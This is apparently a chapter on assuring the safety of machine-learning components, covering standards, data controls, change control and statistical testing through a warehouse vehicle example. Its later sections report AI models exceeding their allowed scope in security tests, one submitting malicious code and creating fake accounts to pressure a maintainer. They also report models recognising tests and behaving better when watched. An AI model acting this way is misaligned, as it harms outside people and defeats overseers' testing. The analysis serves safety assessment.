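The draft third edition would handle this better, because its requirements also depend on whether and where someone would notice an error. According to EL-Sayed, a tool that generates part of a function at the second of four levels of safety impact would need no qualification if its errors were visible in its direct output. It would need the lowest of four grades of confidence if they appeared only in data derived from that output, and the next grade if nobody would detect them. Nobody can find a colour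 error by reading a network's parameters, so the training software needs either a test on the actual vehicle or stronger evidence of its own reliability.

Configuration management keeps track of which versions belong together. The 61508 Association expects it to cover requirements, source code, test results and tools, to prevent unauthorised changes, and to allow developers to rebuild any earlier version. For a neural network, configuration management also has to cover the images, the labels, the labelling instructions and the trained parameters. Developers should store the parameters because repeating the training may not reproduce them exactly.

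### Six techniques applied to a network

Readers disagree about the scope of a table row on AI in Part 3. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reads it as advice against using AI above SIL 1, but the row is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which describes one way of recovering from faults. The committee is reviewing the row. The European railway software standard has a row for AI and machine learning in general. According to the amendment plan in *Railway Applications*, the committee intends to clarify that this table concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools.

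Annex A of TR 5469 is more useful because it goes through the techniques one by one. The table below applies six of them to the network that detects people:

| Technique | Use in ordinary software | Use on the network | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | Keeps programmers away from error-prone constructions | Works for the libraries that run the network, but nobody wrote its parameters | No |
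| Traceability from requirement to design | Shows where the design meets each requirement | Reaches the network as a whole, but no identifiable part of it handles kneeling people | Partly |
| Structural test coverage | Shows that tests have run every branch of the code | A typical network has no branches, so one image can run all of its code | In name only |
| Formal proof | Shows that a property holds for every input | Feasible for some portions, hardly for the whole | Partly |
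| Certified tools | Reduce the risk of errors from compilers and similar software | Certified software can prepare a trained network for use, but training usually relies on uncertified products | Partly |
| Configuration management | Identifies every version | Works once it includes data and parameters | Yes |

Traceability is already difficult at the requirements stage. The annex gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, for which developers would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair. It suggests borrowing from standards for person-detecting sensors, which specify measurable results regardless of the technology used.

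The annex covers only class I technology, which existing standards can handle, and the network is class II at best. Many of its entries consist only of the sentence "Applicable to AI technology elements as well". An assessor shouldn't accept such an entry as a reason for using the technique on a network.

### Requirements for the data

Because training data replace part of a learned component's specification, they need controls of their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives four criteria. For the warehouse vehicle they become four questions:

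1. Does every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis appear in the data, including the worker kneeling beside a dropped box?
2. Do the test images show each situation in all its reasonable variations, such as kneeling in every kind of clothing?
3. Is there enough varied material for each of these, with many different workers?
4. Does the network give the same answer when an image changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as a slightly different camera angle?

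The number of combinations in the second question grows quickly. With four kinds of clothing and three options each for posture, distance, background and how much of the person is visible, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of options, which takes only 12 well-chosen combinations here. But those 12 can include at most 12 of the 36 ways to combine clothing, posture and visibility, so the half-hidden worker kneeling in a cold-store suit could easily be missing.

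Annex C of the report grades such controls, much as the technique tables do:

| Control | Low requirements | Middle requirements | High requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some data for each major risk factor | Every pair of particularly relevant factors | A standard set for each risk, such as every set of three |
| Diversity | Examine the sources for bias | Compare the data with the expected distribution | Look for unexpected correlations |
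| Robustness | Test on parts of the data left out of training | Train on images altered to cause mistakes | Calculate how far an input can change before the answer does |

The annex doesn't link these levels to SILs, so a developer who wants to claim SIL 2 has to justify which level is good enough.

Labels need checking as well. In an example from the report, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each road image, and a third person relabels a random 10% of the images. If two annotators each independently missed 2% of the people in the warehouse images, both would miss 0.04%, or 20 people out of 50,000. This calculation accounts for careless mistakes but not for errors caused by a bad instruction, which all three annotators would follow.

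Test images must be separate from the training images, or a network that has memorised its examples will appear to work. TR 5469 suggests enforcing this through procedures, software or separate teams. In the warehouse, the company should split the images by worker and by recording session. If it shuffled individual video frames instead, nearly identical frames would end up in both the training and test sets.

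These controls don't restore engineers' ability to add a protective measure and test it separately, as they usually can in ordinary software. Extra training images affect the whole network, so images that train it to recognise kneeling workers may make it worse at recognising standing ones.

### A process FMEA for one labelling error

The report recommends applying FMEA to the training process, to find sources of bias and other limitations. It doesn't work through an example. Here is one for a mistake in the labelling instructions, with fictional details:

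| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which step? | Annotators draw a box around each person in an image |
| What goes wrong? | They leave out people who are more than half hidden |
| Why? | The company copied its instructions from a photo-search product, where such people didn't matter |
| What does the network learn? | A head and shoulders above a box are part of the background |
| What could happen? | The vehicle doesn't brake for a worker behind a box |
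| Which checks exist? | A second annotator, a third for 10% of the images, and separate test data |
| Why do they fail? | Everyone follows the same instructions, including the people who label the test data |
| What should change? | A safety engineer compares the instructions with the hazard analysis before labelling starts |
| How will the company know that it worked? | It adds images of half-hidden people to the annotators' work without telling them, and counts how many they mark |

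Without this analysis, the network could pass its test while missing too many people. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 people, of whom 300 are more than half hidden and therefore have no label. The network misses eight of the 9,700 labelled people, a rate of about 0.0008, within its limit of 0.001. It also misses 240 of the 300 hidden people, but the test counts each of those as a correct report that nobody is there. If everyone were labelled, the test would show 248 misses in 10,000, about 25 times the limit.

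After correcting the instructions, the company has to relabel both datasets, retrain the network and repeat all the tests. Relabelling only the training data would produce a better network that appeared to raise false alarms.

Error seeding, the technique in the last row of the table, comes from IEC 61508-3. Engineers plant known mistakes to measure how many of them a check finds. The technique transfers very well from code to data.

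### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) puts such controls in order. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe its six stages and adapt them to networks that learn by trial and error. Applied to the network that detects people, the stages are:

1. **Safety scoping.** The engineers describe the vehicle, the warehouse and the network's role, and allocate a safety requirement to the network: it may miss at most one person in 1,000.
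2. **Safety requirements.** They translate this into terms that machine-learning engineers can use, such as a limit for each kind of clothing.
3. **Data management.** They write requirements for the data, justify them in a report, and collect separate datasets for training and verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the network, record their decisions and run internal tests.
5. **Model verification.** They check the network against the safety requirements. If it fails, they may have to return to data management.
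6. **Model deployment.** They install the network in the vehicle, test the two together and keep a log of erroneous behaviour.

Each stage also produces part of the argument for the safety case. The data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For a network that recognises skin cancer, for example, at least three experts have to check each image and label it cancerous if in doubt, so that fewer cancers are missed, even though this causes more false alarms.

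AMLAS assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning a planner generates its own data as it tries actions, usually in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues adapt every AMLAS stage except the first. Engineers can't easily label a single action as safe, so the requirements apply to whole sequences of actions. In the third stage, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the datasets, and an independent team writes the verification plan.

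The four data properties then apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce real physics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and provide inputs like those from the real sensors (relevance). The training plan has to make the planner explore and revisit situations where appropriate (balance).

Their example, a simulated delivery vehicle, also shows how easily requirements go wrong. One requires the vehicle to avoid hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably permits a collision in at most one mission out of ten, but someone could read it as requiring only one safe mission out of ten. Another forbids more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone but sets no allowable failure rate, so a single violation in a million missions would breach it. The second stage of AMLAS gives engineers a chance to catch such mistakes,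 but in this example the requirements went to the training team without further translation.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

Car makers had the same difficulty with technique lists. Part 6 of ISO 26262 specifies 75 software techniques. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) checked which ones apply to machine learning and proposed that the standard specify a technique's purpose instead of its details. For instance, the standard could require accepted ways of making a design clearer and let the developer choose among them. A process FMEA of labelling could then count towards compliance, although assessors would have more room to disagree about what is accepted.

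ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for machine learning. Werling and colleagues observe that it shifts the focus of safety work from the program to the data and tools, as does BMW's method. Werling and colleagues also found that their statistical methods mostly work whether or not a component has learned its behaviour, but that learned components need extra checks for overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to work well on new ones. ISO/PAS 8800 gives a team a structure for its data controls, but the team still has to derive the miss rate that the data must support.

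### Whether the existing standards apply at all

Some practitioners think adapting the standards is a waste of time. Chambers argues in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* (2025) that the standards are "flat out non-applicable" when AI is part of a control system and that engineers should discard them. Chambers would also keep AI out of the highest-integrity functions.

He argues that IEC 61508 assumes a complete and unambiguous specification that people can test. He describes Tesla's specification as thousands of hours of video, and its final validation as a count of how often drivers have to correct the car. Engineers used to test modules, then subsystems, then the whole system, but a single "blob of data" has replaced that hierarchy. He thinks only another AI could validate such a system, and asks who would validate that AI.

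Jones (2025), replying in the same discussion, points out that nobody has prescribed measures for the safety integrity of human beings either, and nobody fully understands their behaviour. He adds that many established engineering rules have no research behind them. The second point is fair, since the link between the techniques in IEC 61508 and actual failure rates has never been based on measurements. The comparison with humans is weaker, because a network that overlooks cyclists does so in every car that runs it, whereas a driver with the same fault endangers only the people near one car.

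Chambers is right about the techniques that depend on readable code, as the six examples confirm. But his own account of why the standards worked is a reason to keep them. He says they forced his clients to write down requirements, manage versions and have independent people check the work, as textbooks recommended. None of this depends on how a component got its behaviour. Two of his other objections are too broad. He treats driving software as if it were a language model, and he calls these systems nondeterministic, whereas TR 5469 notes that the underlying algorithm is deterministic even when its results are hard to predict.

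Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, warned earlier in the discussion against discarding lessons learned through decades of hard experience, though he accepts that engineers struggle to explain rigorously why the old methods work. Werling and colleagues similarly conclude from experience that existing standards alone can't validate an automated driving system, but that parts of them are still worth using.

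### Retraining as a modification

IEC 61508 requires a formal procedure for changing released safety software, which the 61508 Association describes. Someone submits a request stating the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then use an impact analysis to identify the affected parts and the lifecycle phase the work must return to. After authorisation, named and competent people make the change and repeat every later phase as far as the change requires.

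For the warehouse vehicle, different changes lead back to different phases:

| Change | Where the work restarts |
|---|---|
| The company wants to drive faster | Hazard and risk analysis |
| It issues a new winter jacket | Safety requirements, because the list of clothing changes |
| Engineers correct wrong labels | Realisation, starting with the data |
| They retrain on the same data with a new version of the training software | Realisation, starting with the tool's qualification |

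In ordinary software, impact analysis lets engineers limit retesting. If a change affects one module, they test that module and everything connected to it, and keep their existing evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so engineers can't assume that any part of it is unaffected. They have to repeat all the tests of the network and of the vehicle's response to it.

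A retrained network can get worse at detecting some people even if its overall miss rate stays the same. Suppose the old network missed eight people in the test data and the retrained one also misses eight. The retrained network may detect six of the original eight but miss six people the old one detected, all of them kneeling. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions' results person by person.

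Another gap is that the purchasing department can order the winter jackets without anyone touching the software or submitting a change request. TR 5469 recommends that developers list the foreseeable events that could require a change and define in advance what to do about each. That list should include orders for new clothing.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned this idea into a legal procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps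 its intended use.

A plan for the warehouse vehicle could allow the company to add new clothing to the training data. It would set the number of workers to record and require different workers for the test. The new network would have to meet the limit for the new clothing and for every existing kind. It would also have to run first on a single vehicle that also has a laser scanner. If it failed any condition, the company would keep the old version. A higher speed or a different camera would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

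This arrangement works well for learned components because the assessor judges the limits and the method once, before the company is in a hurry. But it depends on knowing which changes to expect. The developer of a general-purpose model could promise to repeat a set of tests before each release, but can't list the abilities the next version will gain.

### Monitoring in service

Tests before release cover only the conditions that someone thought of, so TR 5469 recommends recording what happens in use and adding new situations to the tests. A network produces no record of the people it misses, so the company needs a second source, such as a log of every time the laser scanner stopped the vehicle for an obstacle while the network detected no one. Staff can then check the images to see whether the obstacle was a person.

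The company should also keep checking that the assumptions behind its evidence still hold. If it counts how many people on the route wear cold-store suits each month, it could notice a change from the expected mix before anyone gets hurt.

Two American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps if other developers' models have the same weakness, but developers will often have to file the first report before anyone knows the cause. Both deadlines run from when the developer knows about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

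California also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law would not require a report if the coding model bypassed an interlock and a customer's engineer corrected the program before anyone was hurt. Yet the developer needs to know about such near misses to estimate how often its model makes this mistake.

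### A model that changes every few weeks

All these procedures assume that a version stays in use long enough for people to assess it and learn from it. Suppose a supplier replaces a hosted language model every three weeks, and a customer who uses it in a machine needs six weeks to reassess a new version:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier releases version A, and the customer starts its assessment |
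| 14 | The supplier discovers a critical incident with version A |
| 17 | New York's deadline for the report |
| 21 | Version B replaces version A |
| 29 | California's deadline for the report |
| 42 | The customer finishes assessing version A, and version C replaces version B |

The customer never has a valid assessment of the version in use. California's report can arrive when the model it describes is no longer available. The customer also can't properly start an impact analysis, because the supplier rarely tells customers exactly what it changed. Configuration management requires the ability to rebuild an earlier version, which the customer can't do.

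Monitoring has the same problem. Suppose the maker of the warehouse vehicle has sold 1,000 of them and updates their network every three weeks. If a person enters each vehicle's path once a year, each version encounters about 58 people. A version that missed one person in 50, which is 20 times the limit, would still have about a 31% chance (0.98⁵⁸) of being replaced before it missed anyone. Combining results from successive versions would help only if the versions failed in similar ways, which retraining does not ensure.

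The vehicle's maker can solve the problem by releasing updates less often. It can also rely on an unchanged guard, so that a worse network causes more stops instead of more injuries. A customer of the language model would need the supplier to keep a fixed version available for as long as the machine runs. Industrial machines often run for 20 years, far longer than suppliers usually keep a language model in service.

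Model updates are easier for the customer to manage if the model only helps to write the machine's program, because the finished program doesn't change when the supplier replaces the model. Engineers would have to qualify each new version only if they relied on its output without reviewing and testing it.

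## Showing by test that dangerous failures are rare enough

Under the company's risk target, the warehouse vehicle's braking function may fail on at most one occasion in 500. Half of that allowance goes to the neural network, which may miss at most one person in 1,000. The controller and the brakes share the other half. Engineers can calculate how often the brakes will fail from wear data, but for the network they have to run tests and count the failures.

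### Failure rates and test intervals

Suppose the brakes fail dangerously at a constant rate λ, and nobody notices until the next brake test. At a time t after the last test, the probability that they have already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt as long as λt is small. Over a test interval T, this probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, so its average is half of λT:

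PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

If the brakes fail twice in a million hours and staff test them every month (730 hours), the PFD is 0.000002 × 730 ÷ 2 = 0.00073. That leaves 0.00027 of the 0.001 limit for the controller. If staff tested the brakes only every three months, the PFD would be about 0.0022, and the brakes alone would exceed the limit for the whole function.

The formula assumes that each test finds every dangerous failure. Suppose the monthly test uses an empty vehicle and misses one failure in ten, and only a yearly inspection with a full load detects those failures. The PFD is then 0.9 × 0.00073 + 0.1 × 0.00876, or about 0.0015, twice the original figure.

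### Counting failure-free tests

A trained network doesn't wear out, so it has no λ. But *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the network's failures are still uncertain to an assessor, who doesn't know which inputs it gets wrong or which it will receive. Engineers can therefore treat each encounter with a person as a trial that fails with some unknown probability p.

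If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a system at the limit with confidence C, engineers choose n so that such a system would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C for n gives:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The whole braking function has a failure probability limit of 0.002 per test. Showing that it meets this limit requires 1,497 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or 2,301 at 99%. The network's own limit of 0.001 requires 2,995 at 95%. Here, 95% confidence means that a braking function that fails exactly one time in 500 would have only a 5% chance of passing all 1,497 tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular vehicle meets its limit.

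Even a function that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 1,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,497 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 14,000 encounters.

If one test fails, the engineers need 2,371 tests in total to support the same claim, and after two failures about 3,150. Before they start, they must decide how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 1,497 tests and extend the series to 2,371 only after one failure. A function exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and the real confidence falls from 95% to about 92%. If they correct the fault instead, they have a new system and must restart the tests from zero.

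### When failures must be extremely rare

For equipment that runs continuously, the same reasoning uses hours instead of trials. The probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3 ÷ λ. The table shows the least evidence that would support each safety integrity level at 95% confidence, if nothing failed:

| Level | Low demand: failure-free tests | High demand or continuous: failure-free operation |
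|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

A company could stage 299 encounters in a week. Showing by test that a system meets SIL 3 in continuous operation would take 1,000 vehicles more than three years, with no changes to the software. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the rate a critical system may have to achieve. Showing that rate by test would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

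Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, while showing a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. They argue that engineers can't reach critical levels just by applying everyday methods more diligently. In conventional systems, most of the assurance comes from understanding how the implementation works. For learned components, assessors have to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which in their view deliver "very low confidence", so they recommend guards.

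### What the formula assumes

The number 1,497 depends on four assumptions: the tests resemble real use, they are independent, someone judges each result correctly, and the system stays the same. All four are easier to defend for a pressure switch than for a neural network.

For tests to resemble real use, each kind of situation has to appear in them as often as it does in service. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. Suppose the company tests with volunteers in yellow vests. The network almost never misses them, so it will almost certainly pass. But if a fifth of the people on the real route wear cold-store suits, and the network misses one in 50 of them, its real miss rate is 0.004, four times its limit. Engineers who test a pressure switch know that pressure and temperature matter, but with a network they may not discover that clothing matters until it has missed someone.

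Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical, but it doesn't solve this problem. Ladkin quotes a 2010 paper on learned flight controls that describes checking them over an "exhaustive state space" with Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates flights under randomly chosen conditions. A random sample can't be exhaustive. It can show how often the controls fail under the mix of conditions somebody chose to simulate.

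Tests are not independent when they share a cause of failure. If 50 volunteers each cross the route 30 times, the company has 1,500 results. But the network's response may depend almost entirely on each person's appearance, in which case the repetitions add almost nothing and the company effectively has 50 trials. Fifty successes support the claim that the miss rate is at most 5.8%, or about one person in 17.

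On a test track, testers can easily check with a tape measure whether the vehicle stopped in time. Recorded images are harder to judge, because annotators tend to overlook the same half-hidden people that the network misses. If annotators overlook half of the network's failures, the company needs about twice as many tests to support the same claim, and it has to know what share they overlook to make that correction.

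The last assumption, that the system stays unchanged, fails every time the network is retrained. A new lens or brighter lamps can also invalidate the count, even if the network stays the same.

### Why functional safety engineers disagree about such evidence

Statistical testing of safety-related software is still controversial. Zhao explains that the probability used in such testing describes the inputs and the assessor's knowledge as well as the program. This answers the possible objection that a probability has no meaning because a program either contains a fault or doesn't.

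The practical objection is stronger. In a figure such as "0.002 with 95% confidence", the confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for the possibility that the volunteers were unlike the workers or that the annotators all made the same mistakes, and running more tests doesn't correct either problem.

The number of faults corrected is a poor guide to how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Correcting 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while correcting a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. These intervals apply to one installation, however. In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, a 5,000-year fault would cause about two failures a year.

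Zhao therefore distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults, so it concentrates on difficult and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail, so it has to use cases in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary use. Someone who tests only kneeling workers in cold-store suits may learn a lot about the network but can't estimate its failure rate from the results without weighting each case by how common it is.

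Learned components lack conventional software's long record, so the case for measuring their failure rates is stronger, even though the assumptions behind the measurement are less secure. An assessor should ask for a statistical test of the warehouse network and treat a pass as one piece of evidence, whose value depends on how well the company knows its own workers.

### How earlier evidence can reduce the testing

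Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they believed before the tests with the results. Suppose an assessor has studied how the company developed its braking function and is 80% sure that it has practically no dangerous faults. For the remaining 20%, the assessor assumes that the function fails one time in 500. After n tests without a failure, the remaining doubt is:

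0.2 × 0.998ⁿ ÷ (0.2 × 0.998ⁿ + 0.8)

This falls below 5% after 779 tests, about half of 1,497. An assessor who started at 50% would need 1,471.

The saving depends on the first belief being realistic. A short conventional program may have practically no dangerous faults, but every perception network misses some people. If the assessor instead believes that a good version of this function fails one time in 1,000, the good and bad versions behave so similarly that telling them apart takes 1,556 failure-free tests, and the prior evidence saves nothing. The assessor also needs a basis for the 80%, and nobody has established how often a well-documented training process produces a good network.

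Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by how much it strengthens an earlier belief and whether it would also support the opposite claim. A test showing that a network detects an upright person in a yellow vest adds very little, because good and bad networks both pass it.

Test results from an earlier version can also help if the change was small. If the assessor counts 1,000 failure-free tests of the old version in full, the new version needs only about 500 more. Counting them in full is hard to justify if the network has been retrained.

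### Why a language model's reliability depends on the user

Zhao's paper, published in November 2026, applies this tradition to large language models. The same model can be much more reliable for one customer than for another, because they ask it for different things and count different things as failures. A benchmark score can't show how reliable the model will be for either of them. Zhao therefore wants assessors to state the users, the conditions, the unit of use and the kind of failure before testing.

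The paper's example is a model that answers customers' billing questions. Each trial is a whole conversation, because earlier answers affect later ones. The model fails seriously if it gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account data or falsely reports that the dispute is resolved. The company accepts the model only if the upper 95% confidence limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. In Zhao's invented result, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company can't accept the model yet.

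Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would produce roughly those figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to get the upper limit below 2.5%.

Each of the four assumptions is harder to meet here than in the warehouse. Users phrase the same request in countless ways, and Zhao cites an experiment in which format changes that preserved meaning altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Conversations can share a customer, a retrieved document or a temporary fault in the service. The judge is often another language model, which may give higher ratings to longer answers or to its own. The system also includes the instructions, filters and document search around the model, any of which the supplier may change. The paper proposes a research programme to deal with these problems but contains no new measurements,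 and Zhao says that nobody has tested the programme as a whole.

An earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote does contain measurements. For *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested four models on two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions. They started a fresh session for every task so that no result could influence the next.

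On the reading questions, GPT-4o answered 90.9% correctly in a yes-or-no set but only 55.2% in a multiple-choice set at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. These accuracies allow a simple calculation for two groups of users:

| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o: next answer correct | GPT-4o: next ten all correct | Sonnet 4.5: next answer correct | Sonnet 4.5: next ten all correct |
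|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The first group would notice little difference between the two models, while the second would find GPT-4o almost useless for ten questions in a row. Both models are old, but the calculation applies to any model with uneven abilities. The shares of questions are illustrative because nobody measured what real users ask.

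The paper also accounts for assessors seldom agreeing on a single starting belief, or prior. Its method uses a set of priors and reports the range of results, an approach called imprecise probability. A wide range shows that the result still depends on opinion. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. One moderate prior gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. The full set of priors gives estimates from 0.29 to 0.43 by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 0.31 to 0.38.

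Such a range doesn't protect against a wrong operational profile. In a simulation with a true reliability of 0.586, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based the mix of tasks on the sizes of the datasets. With 100 to 1,000 samples of each task type, the method's central estimates ran from 0.571 to 0.575, all below the true value. Some of the paper's results for real models also look doubtful. It reports that every model has at least a 0.80 chance of completing the next task, but the accuracies and weights it reports give about 0.68 for GPT-4o.

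A company with a single, well-defined use can show more by testing. The coding model in the risk register bypassed a safety interlock in 20 of 5,000 test programs, or 0.4%. The upper 95% confidence limit for that result is about 0.58%, which is below the company's calculated limit of one program in 150, or 0.67%. The test therefore supports the claim that bypasses are rare enough, provided the 5,000 programs resemble those that customers request and the testers recognised every bypass.

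### Evident and hidden failures

All these calculations concern failures that somebody eventually notices. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure, but a flat spare stays hidden until someone needs it. The former ExxonMobil engineer whose review MIRI published also gives the example of a rarely used refinery valve that sticks open. Nobody notices until a furnace malfunctions and the valve can't cut off the furnace's fuel, causing a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown.

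The formula for the brakes is really a formula for hidden failures, which each brake test makes evident.

Language models can fail in hidden ways too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It left out the transcripts of the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

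Unlike a brake in its monthly test, a model can learn to pass a test if developers train it on the results, because training strengthens whatever leads to a pass. A model trained on tests for deception may become more honest, or it may only become better at recognising the tests, and its score improves equally either way. If it has only learned to recognise the tests, the deception remains and developers can no longer use the tests to find it.

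The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of training, as with the separate test images for the warehouse network. This helps only while the model can't distinguish those tests from real use.

### Models that recognise tests

When a model can recognise tests, the test itself becomes a condition that differs from real use. This violates the first assumption of statistical testing, and no choice of test cases can fully correct it. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one real occasion in 20, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see an average of one failure in 2,000 trials. The model would have a 47% chance of passing 1,497 tests in a row, while an honest model that fails one time in 1,000 would have a 22% chance. The test would therefore favour the first model, even though it is 50 times as dangerous.

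In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

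In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

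They also asked the models directly about the same situation. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. An assessor therefore can't replace a test of behaviour with a questionnaire, even if the answers are sensible.

Newer Anthropic models attacked less, and Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse in this part of the study. But the newer models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be being tested, which generally led them not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised simulations too often for its results to be informative. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about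 whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the newer models' behaviour.

A model may also recognise tests more often than its stated reasoning shows. Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity as well. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the company's system card. It objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness.

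AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said that real people were part of a simulation. But good behaviour from a model that recognised the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Testers can reduce the problem by using real tasks. The company with the coding model can measure the share of programs written for customers that its checker blocks. If that share is 1.2% and the share in tests is 0.4%, the tests understate the danger by a factor of three, either because the model recognised them or because customers ask for different programs. A model's belief that it is being tested could still distort the customer figure, since Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation during ordinary use.

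## The safety case, the independent assessment and the certificate

By this point the warehouse company has a hazard analysis, a safety requirements specification, records of its training data and a test report. A safety case connects these documents in a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. An independent assessor then judges whether the argument holds, and a certifier may issue a certificate based on that judgement.

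### A short safety case for the person detector

Many engineers build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the vehicle's neural network, a short version with fictional results could look like this:

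| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network misses at most one in 1,000 of the people who enter the route |
| Argument | A network that missed more would have less than a 5% chance of detecting everyone in 3,000 independent encounters that resemble real ones |
| Evidence | A report on 3,000 encounters recorded in the warehouse, in which the network detected everyone |

Before accepting this, a colleague asks when the team made the recordings and learns that they all come from the day shift. The vehicle also runs at night, when cleaners push tall carts that hide most of their bodies. If cleaners account for 3% of encounters and the network misses one in 20 of them, its overall miss rate is at least 0.0015, which exceeds the limit of 0.001.

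The doubt defeats the argument because the 3,000 encounters don't resemble real ones, although the test report and the arithmetic still hold. The company could stop using the vehicle at night, which would limit the claim to the conditions it has tested, or it could repeat the test with the right mix of people. About 90 of 3,000 encounters would then involve cleaners, and a network that misses one in 20 cleaners would have only a 1% chance of detecting all 90.

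### Assurance 2.0

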